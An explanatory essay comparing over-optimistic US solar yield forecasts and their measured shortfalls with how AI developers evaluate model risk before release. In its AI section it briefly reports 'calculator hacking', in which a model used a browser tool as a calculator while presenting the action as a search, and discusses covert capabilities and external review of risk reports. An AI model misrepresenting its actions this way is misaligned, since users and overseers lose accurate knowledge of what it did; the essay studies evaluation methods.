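# Lessons from over-optimistic solar yield forecasts for AI risk evaluations

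## What a solar yield estimate and an AI risk evaluation predict

A solar yield estimate is a calculation of how much electricity a planned solar power plant will produce in a year. An AI risk evaluation is a test, or a judgement based on tests, of what harm an AI model could do or is likely to do after release. A bank lends against the yield estimate before construction starts, and an AI company decides whether to release a model before the public has used it.

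A meter records a solar plant's output, so anyone with the readings and the original yield estimate can compare the two. US owners and engineers did this and found that many plants produced less than predicted. *Overestimation of solar output* (Matsui, 2020) put the average shortfall at 6.3% after adjusting for weather. The industry then revised its models and loan terms. AI developers have only begun to make such comparisons, and many of their evaluations contain no prediction that a later measurement could contradict.

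### Who orders a yield estimate, and how engineers build it

The developer, which finds the site and assembles the project, orders the first estimate because nobody can work out what the plant will earn without one. An independent engineer then reviews the project and its estimate for the lenders and investors. Some firms both produce estimates and review them. DNV, for example, describes itself in *Solar energy assessment validation* as a leading independent engineer and a provider of the production assessments that financiers use.

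In *PV yield uncertainty*, Suri (2026), who heads a company that sells solar data, distinguishes three groups that use a solar yield estimate for different purposes. Design engineers use it to choose the layout and equipment. Equity investors, who own the plant, look at how far their return would drop in a bad case. Lenders check whether the plant could repay its debt under cautious assumptions. US projects often also have tax equity investors, who put in money largely in exchange for the project's tax credits.

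*Why Nominal is not P50* (Chaudhari, Campanelli and Juarez, 2026) presents the calculation as a short chain of steps. The engineer starts with a typical weather year, which consists of 8,760 hourly values of sunshine, temperature and wind chosen from a long record to represent an ordinary year at the site. Software combines these values with the datasheets of the panels and the inverters (which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current for the grid) and returns one figure, the nominal energy.

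Along the way the engineer deducts losses. The consultancy SgurrEnergy counts around twenty loss factors in an estimate fit for lenders, and some of them are small. Chawla (2024), in *Pre-construction Solar Energy Yield Assessment*, modelled ten US plants and put three of these losses in the following ranges:

- 0.1 to 1% for brief peaks of sunshine in which the panels produce more than the inverters can pass on;
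- 0.5 to 2% for rows of panels that shade one another on uneven ground;
- up to 0.5% for strong winds, when the panels turn to a protective angle.

Availability is the share of time, or of potential energy, for which the equipment works. US estimates traditionally use a figure of 99%, which lowers the predicted yield by another 1%.

Each deduction is a percentage of the output left after the previous ones, so deductions of 1, 1, 2 and 0.5% together remove 4.4%. No single deduction looks important, but if an engineer set each of twenty deductions half a percentage point too low, the estimate would be roughly 10% too high.

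### P50, P90 and P99

Nobody expects a plant to produce exactly the nominal energy. Financiers therefore ask for a range, which engineers express as probabilities of exceedance. The P50 is the yearly output that the plant has a 50% chance of exceeding, and it serves as the base case in the financing. The P90 is a lower figure, which the plant should exceed with 90% probability, and the P99 is lower again, with a 99% probability. If the possible outcomes follow a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve), both follow from the P50 and the relative standard deviation *s*, which measures how widely outcomes spread around the middle:

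P90 = P50 × (1 − 1.282 × *s*)

P99 = P50 × (1 − 2.326 × *s*)

The multipliers come from the bell curve, where 10% of the area lies more than 1.282 standard deviations below the middle and 1% lies more than 2.326 below. A plant with a P50 of 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) and an *s* of 6% has a P90 of 92.3 GWh and a P99 of 86.0 GWh.

These gaps affect the owners disproportionately because lenders and tax equity investors are paid first from the plant's cash, and the owners get what remains. Matsui estimates that the owners' cash yield halves if the plant settles at its P90 level. Lenders size the loan against the lower figures as well as the P50.

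The value of *s* is itself an estimate. Engineers usually calculate it by squaring the size of each source of uncertainty, adding the squares and taking the square root. *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, separates year-to-year variation in weather, which no study can remove, from model error, which comes from incomplete knowledge and can be reduced with better data. Suppose that in the example weather contributes 3% and everything else 5.2%, which combine to 6%. Over a ten-year average, the weather part shrinks to under 1% because good and bad years offset each other, but the rest stays at 5.2%. The ten-year P99 is therefore 87.7 GWh, only a little higher than the one-year figure.

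In practice, engineers can use the same label for different calculations. kWh Analytics' *Solar Risk Assessment 2019* (2019) warned that an engineer's P99 often reflected only the worst year of sunshine in a hundred, with no allowance for error in the model. Elser (2024), in *Financier's View on Solar Uncertainty Analysis*, compared ten-year P99 figures from independent engineers on behalf of the bank Wells Fargo. The figures were about 87% of the P50, but ranged from 83% to 94%. Under the formula above, that range corresponds to an *s* from 7.3% down to 2.6%, so the engineers disagreed widely about how uncertain yield estimates are.

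### Bias and scatter

Scatter is the spread of results around the right value. Bias is an average error in one direction across many forecasts. Analysts check for both using a performance index, which is measured output divided by forecast output, after adjusting for stated factors such as weather. If the indices for a group of plants range from 0.9 to 1.1 and average 1, the forecasts have scatter but no bias. If the indices average 0.95, the forecasts are biased, even if the results cluster tightly.

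The P90 and P99 formulas account for scatter around the P50, but not for error in the P50 itself. If the 100 GWh plant's true median output is 95 GWh a year, with the same 6% spread, it has a 19% chance of reaching its forecast P50 in a given year and a 68% chance of reaching its forecast P90. Its output would fall below the forecast P99 about once in 17 years, rather than once in 100.

Sandia National Laboratories points out that weather risk tends to average out across plants in different regions, while an error in the model may persist across all of them. A lender with fifty loans based on the same faulty method therefore has the same percentage shortfall on all fifty.

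Detecting a bias in a yield estimate takes years of data. A plant should fall below its P50 in half of all years, so missing it in one year is not unusual. Chawla adds that sunshine, availability and curtailment (output the plant could have produced but had to withhold, usually on the grid operator's orders) all change from year to year, so a single year's raw output is a poor test of the estimate. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a US plant that matched its estimate well over a longer period, reaching its P50 in eight of 16 years and its P90 in 14.

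### What AI evaluations claim

AI developers, too, test a model to help them decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. The answers differ between tests of capability, tests of behaviour, and judgements of risk.

*Capability tests* measure what a model can do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability, roughly, as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several ways to look for dangerous capabilities. The simplest is to compare the new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer judged safe to release. Evaluators can also test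 for one skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as a laboratory technique that a novice would need to make a biological weapon. The most demanding method is to simulate a large part of the threat with and without the model's help and measure the difference. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published frameworks that list in advance the capabilities that would call for safeguards, and the tests check whether a model has any of them.

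The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten times against a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. The model completed the attack three times. This result is a measurement, so later events cannot contradict it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 39% of the challenges in Irregular's "Hard" class and none in the "Elite" class. If a developer concluded from this that the model cannot do Elite tasks, however, the conclusion would be a forecast about every later user, including those with more time, better tools and cleverer prompts. One success would refute it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests are generally not enough to rule out a harmful capability.

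Some capability statements make no prediction. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. That statement gives a reason for precaution, but no later discovery could make it false.

*Behaviour tests* measure what a model tends to do, which researchers call its propensity. A model may be able to produce instructions for a biological weapon and still decline every request for them. Some behaviour tests do not yield a forecast. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides material for placing models on scales for traits such as risk aversion. Neither a position on such a scale nor a failure rate on prompts that evaluators picked because they cause trouble predicts how often a given act will occur.

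*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers take past conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and use the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as the forecast. For GPT-5.4, one behaviour they forecast was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2 in real use. The forecast was badly wrong, but the researchers could find that out because they had predicted a rate that could be measured after release. This is the closest AI counterpart to a P50, although it works only for fairly common behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating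 deployment* (2026) puts the lower limit at about one in 200,000 messages.

*Risk judgements* combine both kinds of result with assumptions about safeguards and expected use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases one such judgement on a series of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment (behaviour or aims that the developer did not intend). The conclusions tend to be expressed in words, as when Anthropic judged the overall risk for Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". A catastrophe would count heavily against this judgement, but a year without one would barely support it, because such years would also occur if the risk were moderate. The separate claims are easier to disprove. For example, finding a strong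 covert capability would contradict the first.

Experts can also disagree about a risk judgement when nothing has happened. METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's position resembles that of an independent engineer, but the two answer to different parties. An engineer works for lenders, who lose money if the estimate is too high. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR, although it appeared without redactions.

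### What counts as optimistic

An optimistic forecast makes the outcome look better than it turns out to be. An optimistic solar forecast overestimates output, such as 100 GWh for a plant that produces 95, while an optimistic AI risk evaluation underestimates risk, such as 1.7 cases when the actual figure is 35.2.

A test for dangerous capabilities is optimistic when it understates what a model can do. Stanford HAI is concerned about the opposite error, that companies overstate what their models can do. Overstating a skill may mislead a customer, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it errs on the side of caution.

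The two fields also differ in how long it takes to find out whether a prediction was right. A solar plant runs for decades, so an error discovered in the fourth year still matters to its lenders. AI models are replaced quickly. Williams and colleagues, for example, drew on four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Common misbehaviour shows up in that time, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence about the most serious risks as slow to emerge and difficult to assess.

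| | Solar yield estimate | AI evaluation | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Energy per year, with P50, P90 and P99 | Task success; rate of misbehaviour; level of risk, often in words | Good for misbehaviour rates, weak for the others |
| Forecaster | Consultant or independent engineer | Usually the model's developer, sometimes with an outside reviewer | Weak: developers assess their own product |
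| User | Lenders, tax equity and equity investors | The developer, when it decides on release; outside readers of its reports | Weak: forecaster and main user are often the same company |
| Outcome measure | Metered output, adjusted for weather and curtailment | Misbehaviour counted in real use; capabilities discovered later; actual harm | Good for common misbehaviour, weak for capabilities, weakest for catastrophe |
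| Time until known | A year for a first reading, several years to separate bias from scatter | Weeks or months for common misbehaviour; no fixed date for the rest | Weak for anything rare |

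## How forecasts were compared with output, and the shortfall that appeared

A solar plant can fall short of its P50 because the estimate was too high, the year was cloudy, the grid operator ordered it to cut its output, or equipment broke down. Dividing metered output by the forecast combines all these effects, so analysts adjust for some of them before calculating the performance index. Their adjustments and starting forecasts differ, and their figures for the US shortfall range from about 3% to 13%.

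### The steps of a comparison

The analyst first has to find the P50 estimated before construction. A project can have more than one, because the independent engineer's estimate may differ from the figure in the financing model. The finished plant must also match the one in the estimate. Many projects drop out at this stage, as Jog, Ling and Kharait (2019) explain in *Great Expectations*. Their employer, DNV (then DNV GL), had assessed more than 10.3 gigawatts (GW) of planned solar plants in the US and Canada since 2007, but developers changed some of these projects and never built others. Only 39 projects, totalling 1.2 GW, had both a suitable estimate and at least a year of output data.

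The metered output comes from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects and publishes monthly production data from power plants. Jog and colleagues found that the monthly figures sometimes disagreed with the owners' invoices, although the yearly totals matched. The EIA figures also cover only what a plant delivered, not how much it lost to curtailment or breakdowns.

The third step is to adjust for the year's weather. Output is roughly proportional to sunshine, so after a year with 3% less sunshine than average, the analyst lowers the expected output by 3%. kWh Analytics takes its sunshine figures from SolarAnywhere, a dataset produced by Clean Power Research, which puts the yearly values within 4.5% of the truth with 95% confidence. At a single plant, an error of that size could hide a shortfall or make one appear where there is none. Random errors largely cancel across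 hundreds of plants, but if the dataset overstated each year's sunshine by 2% at every site, every plant would appear to fall about 2% short.

The weather adjustment removes the effect of good and bad years, but it should not remove an error in the forecast's estimate of the average year. REGlobal, in an extract from a DNV article, gives the example of a financial model based on 1,800 kilowatt-hours of sunshine per square metre a year at a site where the long-term average is 1,750. Even after weather correction, the plant's output will be about 3% below forecast over its life. This error belongs in the index because the assumed sunshine was part of the forecast.

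Analysts add curtailed energy back to the measured output, because the plant could have produced it. They can also add back energy lost to breakdowns, at least to the extent that availability fell below the level assumed in the estimate. Both adjustments require records that many analysts do not have. DNV later repeated its comparison with separate figures for curtailment and availability, which it had for 13 projects.

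Even detailed records can leave the size of a loss uncertain. EPRI, a non-profit energy research institute in the US, collects readings every five minutes from each inverter. Fregosi (2026), in *Quantifying Losses and Failure Rates in Large-Scale PV Fleets*, estimated the loss from inverter downtime at between 1.8% and 4.8%. The estimate is a range because some readings were missing, and without a second meter EPRI could not tell whether the inverter had stopped or only its data link had failed. The gap of 3 percentage points is as large as the whole shortfall in some of the studies below.

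The last adjustment lowers the expected figure a little each year, because equipment loses output as it ages. According to S&P Global (2020), kWh Analytics lowers each P50 at the rate the plant's owner assumed. A plant that ages faster than that will therefore show a growing shortfall. If the assumed rate is 0.5% a year and the analyst forgets this step, the index for a plant in its fifth year will be about 2% too low.

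With all of the adjustments in place, the calculation is:

Performance index = (metered output + curtailed energy) × (assumed availability ÷ actual availability) ÷ (P50 for that year × actual sunshine ÷ average sunshine)

### A worked example

Suppose a plant's P50 for the year, after allowing for ageing, is 200 GWh, and its meter records 180 GWh. Sunshine was 3% below average, so the expected output was 194 GWh. The grid operator curtailed 4 GWh. The equipment was available 97% of the time, while the estimate assumed 99%.

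| Adjusted for | Output (GWh) | Expected output (GWh) | Performance index | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 | 200 | 0.900 | 10.0% |
| Sunshine | 180 | 194 | 0.928 | 7.2% |
| Sunshine and curtailment | 184 | 194 | 0.948 | 5.2% |
| Sunshine, curtailment and availability | 187.8 | 194 | 0.968 | 3.2% |

A lender checking whether the plant earned enough to pay its debts that year needs the raw 10%, unless the electricity buyer also pays for curtailed energy. An investor estimating how much the plant can produce in an ordinary year, with the same standard of maintenance and no curtailment, would use the 5%. An engineer checking the rest of the calculation (the average sunshine, panels, inverters and loss deductions) would use the 3%. The 7% combines the effects of the plant's performance and the grid operator's decisions, but it is often the best figure an analyst can get from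 public data.

The 3% should not be treated as the true error of the P50, because the estimate assumed 99% availability, which the plant did not reach. Adjusting for the difference shows how well the rest of the model worked, but it also leaves out the effect of a mistaken assumption that investors relied on. The case for removing curtailment is stronger, at least for DNV's estimates. Jog and colleagues state that these did not model curtailment, so the engineers had made no forecast of it that could be wrong, although owners lose revenue from curtailment just as they do from low availability.

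### Fitch's early results

Fitch Ratings' *Encouraging Early Results for Solar Power Projects* (2015) reported that the photovoltaic plants whose debt the agency monitored had exceeded their P50s by an average of 9% in their early years. According to pv magazine's *Large-scale PV projects show strong performance in early review*, Fitch had looked at only five photovoltaic plants, four in the US and one in Italy, and one US plant that concentrates sunlight. Three of the five photovoltaic plants had capacities of more than 500 megawatts. Yvette Dennis of Fitch cautioned that long-term performance remained uncertain, and Raj Prabhu, who heads the research firm Mercom Capital, warned against applying the findings to all solar projects.

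Fitch attributed the surplus to more sunshine than expected, better availability, less curtailment than forecast, and more capacity online. A fully adjusted performance index would remove the effects of sunshine, availability and curtailment, and checking the finished plant against the estimate would catch the extra capacity. The 9% surplus was good news for lenders, but it is weak evidence that the engineers had set their P50s too low.

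Fitch covered more projects in later reviews. Solar Industry's *Fitch* reported that in one of them, 70% of yearly solar results since 2011 were at or above P50 and 3% were more than 10% below it. Fitch had excluded the ramp-up phase, before a new plant reaches full output. Its next review drew on 182 yearly results from 58 wind and solar projects. According to pv magazine USA, 86% of the yearly solar results were within 5% of P50 or better, and 7% were more than 10% below it. In March 2021, S&P Global (2021) reported that the share within 5% of P50 or better had dropped to 73%, with 6% significantly below P50.

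"Within 5% or better" is a lenient test for bias, because a plant that fell 4% short every year would always pass it. The 2021 figures alone cannot show whether average output was above or below the forecast, and they are compatible with a modest shortfall. If yearly results followed a bell curve centred 1.7% below P50, with a standard deviation of 5.3%, 73% would be within 5% or better and 6% would be more than 10% below. Fitch concluded that solar projects tended to meet or exceed their initial estimates, and its earlier figure of 70% at or above P50 supports that.

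### DNV's comparison with its own estimates

In 2019 DNV compared the output of US solar plants with its own preconstruction estimates. DNV's *Solar Power Performance* describes 72 project-years of data from 39 projects, where a project-year is one year of output from one plant. DNV excluded five project-years because of exceptionally low availability, high curtailment or prolonged operating problems, which left 67. It took output data from the EIA and adjusted for each year's sunshine, but it could not correct for curtailment or breakdowns in the remaining project-years.

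Jog and colleagues report a median shortfall of 3.1% across projects and 2.1% across project-years. The second measure gives older plants more weight. More than half of the data, 35 project-years, came from plants in their first year, when start-up problems are common. Without first-year data, the median shortfall was 1.7% across projects and 1.9% across project-years.

The same dataset supports a shortfall of anywhere from 1.7% to 3.1%, depending on how the analyst counts. The lower figures are a better guide to a plant's later years, but they rest on very little data, because the plants had been running for an average of 1.7 years and removing the first year left 32 project-years. The 3.1% figure includes start-up problems, which also cost the owners money. Half of the capacity was in California, and Jog and colleagues called the sample limited.

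*System-level performance and degradation of 21 GWDC of utility-scale PV plants* (Bolinger, Gorman and colleagues, 2020), a larger study by two US government laboratories, examined 411 plants that started operating between 2007 and 2016 and together produced more than half of US solar electricity in 2017. In their first year, however, these plants generally met both the study's own modelled output and published expectations. After that, output fell by about 1.3% a year, while forecasts commonly allowed for 0.5%. At those rates, a plant that matched its estimate in the first year would be about 4% short in its sixth and 7% short in its tenth.

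The two studies appear to disagree about the first year, which was the weakest in DNV's data but satisfactory in the laboratories' data. One likely reason is that Bolinger and colleagues used only full calendar years, so a plant that opened in May would enter their data the following January, after most of its start-up problems. DNV removed only each plant's first month. The laboratories' results also suggest that a study of young plants will find a smaller shortfall than a study of the same plants a few years later.

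### kWh Analytics' figures from 2020 to 2026

In October 2020 kWh Analytics published its first Solar Generation Index, which compared financed P50s with actual output from 2016 to 2019. kWh Analytics (2020) worked with ten of the fifteen largest US solar owners, and the projects, each larger than 1 MW, made up about 30% of the country's non-residential solar. The average shortfall was 6.3%, after the company adjusted for weather and for each owner's assumed rate of ageing. S&P Global quotes a statement that the results "do not incorporate system losses due to utility curtailment", which most likely means that the company had also removed curtailment from the shortfall.

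Projects varied widely around the average. A quarter of them missed their forecasts by more than 10%. Matsui, then chief executive of kWh Analytics, wrote that the top quarter were meeting their P50s. If the forecasts had been unbiased, about half should have done so.

The 2021 index gave a range instead of a single average. Martin (2021), in *Solar Output Forecasts*, reported that projects had produced 5 to 13% less than their P50s between 2011 and 2020, after adjusting for weather. The data came from 350 projects with a total capacity of more than 10,000 MW. The gap was widest in the Southwest, while projects in the Pacific Northwest did better than forecast. Results had become noticeably worse since 2016.

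The next edition, kWh Analytics' *2022 Solar Generation Index* (2022), used data from more than 500 systems. Their weather-adjusted output in 2021 averaged nearly 8% below the financed P50s. Clean Power Research, which supplied the sunshine data, gives a shortfall of 7 to 13% for plants built after 2015 and notes that plants from the early 2010s had done better. Panels that follow the sun and panels on fixed mounts both produced about 8% less than forecast, so tracking equipment does not explain the shortfall.

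The highest average underperformance, 8.6%, appeared in kWh Analytics' 2025 *Solar Risk Assessment*, an annual collection of short articles by firms across the industry, according to the company's announcement (kWh Analytics, 2025). The figure compares output with P50 estimates and draws on more than 34,000 system-months between 2015 and 2023, according to PV Tech's *Once you hit a critical mass, you become a target* (2025). That is equivalent to about 315 systems reporting every month for nine years. Cristina Daimiel, an analyst at the monitoring company Clir Renewables, writes in *Solar Performance Gaps* that performance declined from year to year over the period and that 2023 was among the weakest years.

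The 2026 edition does not appear to update the figure. kWh Analytics (2026) listed the titles of all 19 articles in its announcement, and none includes a new average shortfall against P50. Several articles concern single causes of lost output, such as twisting trackers or fungus on the glass. In a 2026 interview with the podcast SunCast, chief executive Jason Kaminsky said that plants as a whole underperformed by "six or 7%" and spoke of a plant producing 93% of what it could in theory. He prefaced the number with "I don't know" and did not describe a new analysis, so it is a recollection rather than a revised estimate. The company's latest detailed figure is therefore still 8.6%, which covers output only up to 2023.

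### Why the figures differ

The table sets out the comparisons by what each one measured.

| Comparison | Plants | Forecast | Adjustments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch Ratings, 2015 | Five photovoltaic plants with rated debt | P50 at financing | Sunshine still included | 9% above |
| DNV, 2019 | 39 US projects | DNV's own estimates | Sunshine | 3.1% below (median) |
| Bolinger and colleagues, 2020 | 411 US plants | Researchers' modelling and published expectations | Weather and curtailment | As expected in first year, then a faster decline than forecast |
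| kWh Analytics, 2020 | About 30% of US non-residential solar | Financed P50 | Weather, assumed ageing and probably curtailment | 6.3% below (average) |
| kWh Analytics' index, 2021 | 350 US projects | P50 | Weather | 5 to 13% below |
| kWh Analytics, 2022 | More than 500 US systems | Financed P50 | Weather | 7 to 13% below for plants built after 2015 |
| kWh Analytics, 2025 | More than 34,000 system-months | P50 | Curtailment probably still included | 8.6% below (average) |

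Fitch and kWh Analytics studied different plants. Fitch looked only at projects whose debt it rated, most of them outside the US. Green Building Africa, reporting on the review with the 86% figure, counted 69 wind and solar borrowers in 12 countries, nearly half of them in Latin America and 40% in North America. kWh Analytics' index included US plants down to 1 MW, whether or not an agency had rated their debt. Age also matters, because Fitch's 2015 sample consisted of plants completed between 2011 and 2014, and kWh Analytics found that plants from the early 2010s came closer to their forecasts than newer ones. Fitch could therefore have been right about its projects and kWh Analytics about the later US fleet.

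The gap between DNV's 3.1% and kWh Analytics' 6.3% is harder to explain, because differences in adjustment do not seem to account for it. DNV left ordinary curtailment in its shortfall, while kWh Analytics apparently took it out. The plant in the worked example would have a shortfall of 7% by DNV's method and 5% by kWh Analytics', so this difference alone should have made DNV's figure larger.

The choice of P50 probably matters more. DNV tested estimates from one firm, all made with its standard methods from after 2014, while the financed P50s in the index came from many engineers and deals. S&P Global quotes kWh Analytics as writing that forecasts could "vary dramatically depending on who is running the model". If an owner can choose between estimates, the financing may be based on one of the higher ones. Comparing output with financed P50s measures the error in investors' expectations,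 so the result is not interchangeable with DNV's, which measures one engineering firm's error.

DNV also reported a median, while kWh Analytics reported an average. A few plants with very poor output pull an average down but hardly affect a median. In the 2020 index, a quarter of projects were more than 10% short and a quarter roughly met their P50s. If results were evenly spread between those two points, the median shortfall would be around 5%. Comparing medians would then close about 40% of the gap with DNV. Plant age may account for some of the rest, because DNV's plants were young and the laboratories found that shortfalls grow with time.

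The rise from 6.3% to 8.6% does not prove that forecasts became worse, because the two figures cover different plants and years and probably treat curtailment differently. Daimiel lists curtailment among the causes that the 2025 report gave for its 8.6%, whereas the 2020 index had apparently excluded it. If so, some of the increase reflects orders from grid operators to cut output. The 2022 finding that newer plants did worse than older ones is better evidence that forecasts became worse, because it compares plants within one study. Gregory Lehv, a senior vice president at kWh Analytics, told PV Tech that the trend was staying the same or "getting a little bit worse".

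Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. kWh Analytics sells insurance against shortfalls, including the solar revenue put, which guarantees a plant's owners a minimum level of output. The case for buying it is stronger if forecasts are unreliable. The company also announced its 2020 index together with a new service that checks production estimates against data from similar plants. But it uses its data to price insurance, so it would lose customers to cheaper cover if it exaggerated the risk, and its insurers would pay more claims if it understated the risk.

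DNV sells yield estimates and has an interest in showing that they are accurate. It also chose the sample and the exclusions when it tested them. It still published a result that reflected badly on its work, which makes it more believable that a shortfall existed than if only an insurance company had reported one. DNV has since revised its methods and reported a much smaller gap.

Later sources that repeat these numbers add little independent support. Fregosi, for example, gives a range of 5 to 8% below financial P50s, but cites four editions of kWh Analytics' *Solar Risk Assessment* along with other work. He also quotes the company's caution that monthly operating reports lack the detail to identify root causes. The evidence that US plants fell short of their forecasts comes from firms with opposing interests and is fairly strong, but the evidence for an average as high as 8.6% comes from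 one company's database.

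## Why the estimates erred in the same direction

The US estimates were too high on average, which random mistakes alone would not explain. If an engineer got each of twenty loss deductions wrong by half a percentage point at random, most of the errors would cancel. The typical total error would be about 2.2%, and the estimate would be too low as often as too high. Engineers blame the bias mainly on physical effects that their models left out. Others, including Richard Matsui of kWh Analytics, point to the developers, who profit from a high estimate and can choose among engineers. The cause affects the remedy, because a better model does not stop a developer from picking the highest of several estimates.

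### Clipping within the hour

Most large solar plants have more panel capacity than inverter capacity. *Plant-level performance and degradation of 31 GWDC of utility-scale PV* (Bolinger, Gorman et al., 2022) reports that the average ratio of panel to inverter capacity rose from 1.19 in US plants built in 2011 to 1.37 in those built in 2018. A high ratio gives the grid a steadier supply and suits sites with a limited grid connection (Blakesley et al., 2026). In strong sun, however, the inverter holds the output at its limit, and the plant loses the excess through what engineers call clipping.

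Yield estimates include clipping, but most calculate it from hourly averages. Suppose a plant's inverters have a limit of 100 MW. During an hour of broken cloud, the panels could supply 130 MW for the first half hour and 60 MW for the second. The average is 95 MW, which is below the limit, so an hourly model predicts 95 MWh. The plant actually delivers 100 MW and then 60 MW, for a total of 80 MWh.

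This error can only go one way. For power *P* and limit *L*:

average of min(*P*, *L*) ≤ min(average of *P*, *L*)

The hourly model's output matches the actual output if the power stays above the inverter's limit for the whole hour, as at noon on a clear day, or below it, as on an overcast morning. If the power crosses the limit during the hour, the model overstates the output.

*The Effect of Inverter Loading Ratio on Energy Estimate Bias* (Anderson, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) measured the error at six US sites. It used a year of one-minute power readings from inverters that rarely reached their limits, and applied lower, artificial limits to imitate capacity ratios between 1.2 and 1.5. To simulate a real plant's output, it capped each minute's reading before averaging over the hour. An hourly model averages first and then caps, which overestimated output by 0 to 0.9% at a ratio of 1.2,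 0.7 to 1.9% at 1.4, and 1.5 to 2.8% at 1.5.

They also modelled the same systems in PVsyst, which they say engineers use for most large solar financings. They scaled the power readings so that PVsyst had no error for the original design, then raised the capacity ratio. At a ratio of 1.5, PVsyst's estimates were 1.9 to 4.5% too high. The largest errors came from two tiny test arrays, and at the four bigger systems PVsyst's error stayed close to the one calculated from the readings. Better maintenance cannot recover the overestimated energy, because the plant was never able to deliver it.

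Other estimates of the error vary. In the industry report that REGlobal excerpted, NextEra Analytics used readings from 65 weather stations and found an error of about 1 to 4%. Chawla's lower range of 0.1 to 1% comes from satellite data at five-minute intervals. That range may be too low, since Anderson and colleagues show that satellite data miss the brightest peaks even at short intervals. Each satellite reading covers an area kilometres wide, which smooths out small gaps in the clouds.

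Researchers knew about averaging errors long before the shortfall studies. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2005 conference paper on the subject, and Hansen and Stein's *Effect of Time Averaging on Estimation of Photovoltaic System Performance* isolated the error that averaged weather data cause in the panels' output. DNV's *Hourly Modeling Correction in Solar Energy Assessment* explains that engineers kept using hourly data because the available datasets and software did. The error also mattered less when capacity ratios were lower and developers built mostly in places with clear skies. Blakesley et al. still used hourly data in 2026 to represent typical design practice.

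Clipping accounts for only part of the error at real plants. In *Validation of Subhourly Clipping Loss Error Corrections*, Parikh, Perry and colleagues (2021) modelled two Georgia plants with capacity ratios of about 1.4. Their estimates were 5.4% and 7.8% too high, and correcting for clipping reduced the errors to 4.6% and 6.6%. They used half-hourly data, and the correction would have been somewhat larger in an hourly model. They then discarded readings where the satellite data disagreed with sunshine measured on site, or where the plant's power was far from the modelled value. In the remaining 55 to 60% of the data, the corrected estimates were only 1.8% and 2.8% too high, so much of the original gap probably came from poor sunshine data and equipment problems.

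### Uneven ground and strong wind

Many US solar plants mount their panels on trackers, which turn them from east to west during the day. When the sun is low, the trackers tilt the panels less steeply to keep each row from shading the one behind it. One angle works for every row on level ground, but on sloping or rolling ground some rows still shade others, and a shaded panel can also reduce the output of the panels wired in series with it. According to Chawla, engineers used to model sites as perfectly flat, which was reasonable when developers built mainly on level ground in the Southwest.

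In kWh Analytics' *Solar Risk Assessment* (2021), DNV estimated the loss caused by terrain at 21 tracker sites from its 2019 comparison. It ran more than 200 simulations to relate the loss to slope, row spacing and the share of diffuse light, then applied the result to each site's terrain. The median loss was 2.1%, and the worst exceeded 6%. The projects in the 2019 comparison had fallen a median of 3.1% short of their estimates, so terrain alone could explain much of that gap.

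Uneven ground reduces output on average, because shading affects slopes in most directions, but it can increase output on south-facing slopes, where panels receive more sun. In an example in kWh Analytics' *Solar Risk Assessment* (2022), DNV calculated a 3% loss from uneven ground and a 1% gain from north–south slopes.

Strong wind has a much smaller effect. Trackers respond to it by turning their panels to a protective angle, flat on some trackers and steep on others, which is usually not the best for catching sunlight. DNV estimated a median loss of 0.05% for the same 21 sites. Even Chawla's upper figure of 0.5% would explain little of the shortfall.

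### Availability and ageing

Forecasts usually assume 99% availability, which allows for about three and a half days of lost production a year, including grid outages. Chawla compared this assumption with about 1,800 months of records from 68 US projects. Excluding each project's first six months, yearly availability had a median of 98.2% and an average of 97.7%, and only 20 to 25% of years exceeded 99%. Availability averaged 92% in the first six months, so a plant's first year would average about 95%, four points below the usual assumption.

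Inverters cause most of the lost time. Dumoulin-Smith, in *Bank of America on Utility-scale solar*, cites an analysis of a 3 GW fleet in which inverters were available about 97% of the time and caused around 80% of the losses unrelated to weather. Availability ranged from 94% for the worst manufacturer's inverters to 99% for the best. Repairs often have to wait for the manufacturer's own technician, because another firm's work could void the warranty. The asset manager Radian Generation reported in the 2021 *Solar Risk Assessment* that the average repair time for outages needing such a visit rose from 6.9 days in early 2019 to 19.6 days in early 2020, when the pandemic restricted travel.

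The 99% figure may once have been about right. In Chawla's data, average availability fell from around 99% in 2017–2019 to around 97% in 2020–2022, though the data cover fewer projects in the earlier years and Chawla could not tell whether the decline was temporary. If the decline was real, the engineers who used 99% in 2016 made a fair assumption that later went out of date, and part of the shortfall can be explained without bad modelling or a motive to exaggerate.

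The ageing assumption of 0.5% a year had a more basic flaw. Analysts at kWh Analytics trace it to a 2016 review that drew mostly on data from individual panels, but a whole plant also loses output when inverters fail more often, trackers stick, or overgrown vegetation shades the panels. Bolinger and colleagues warned in 2020 that investors seemed to confuse the rates for panels and plants. Their 2022 study found a decline of 1.2% a year across all plants, but only 0.7% in newer and larger plants with higher capacity ratios.

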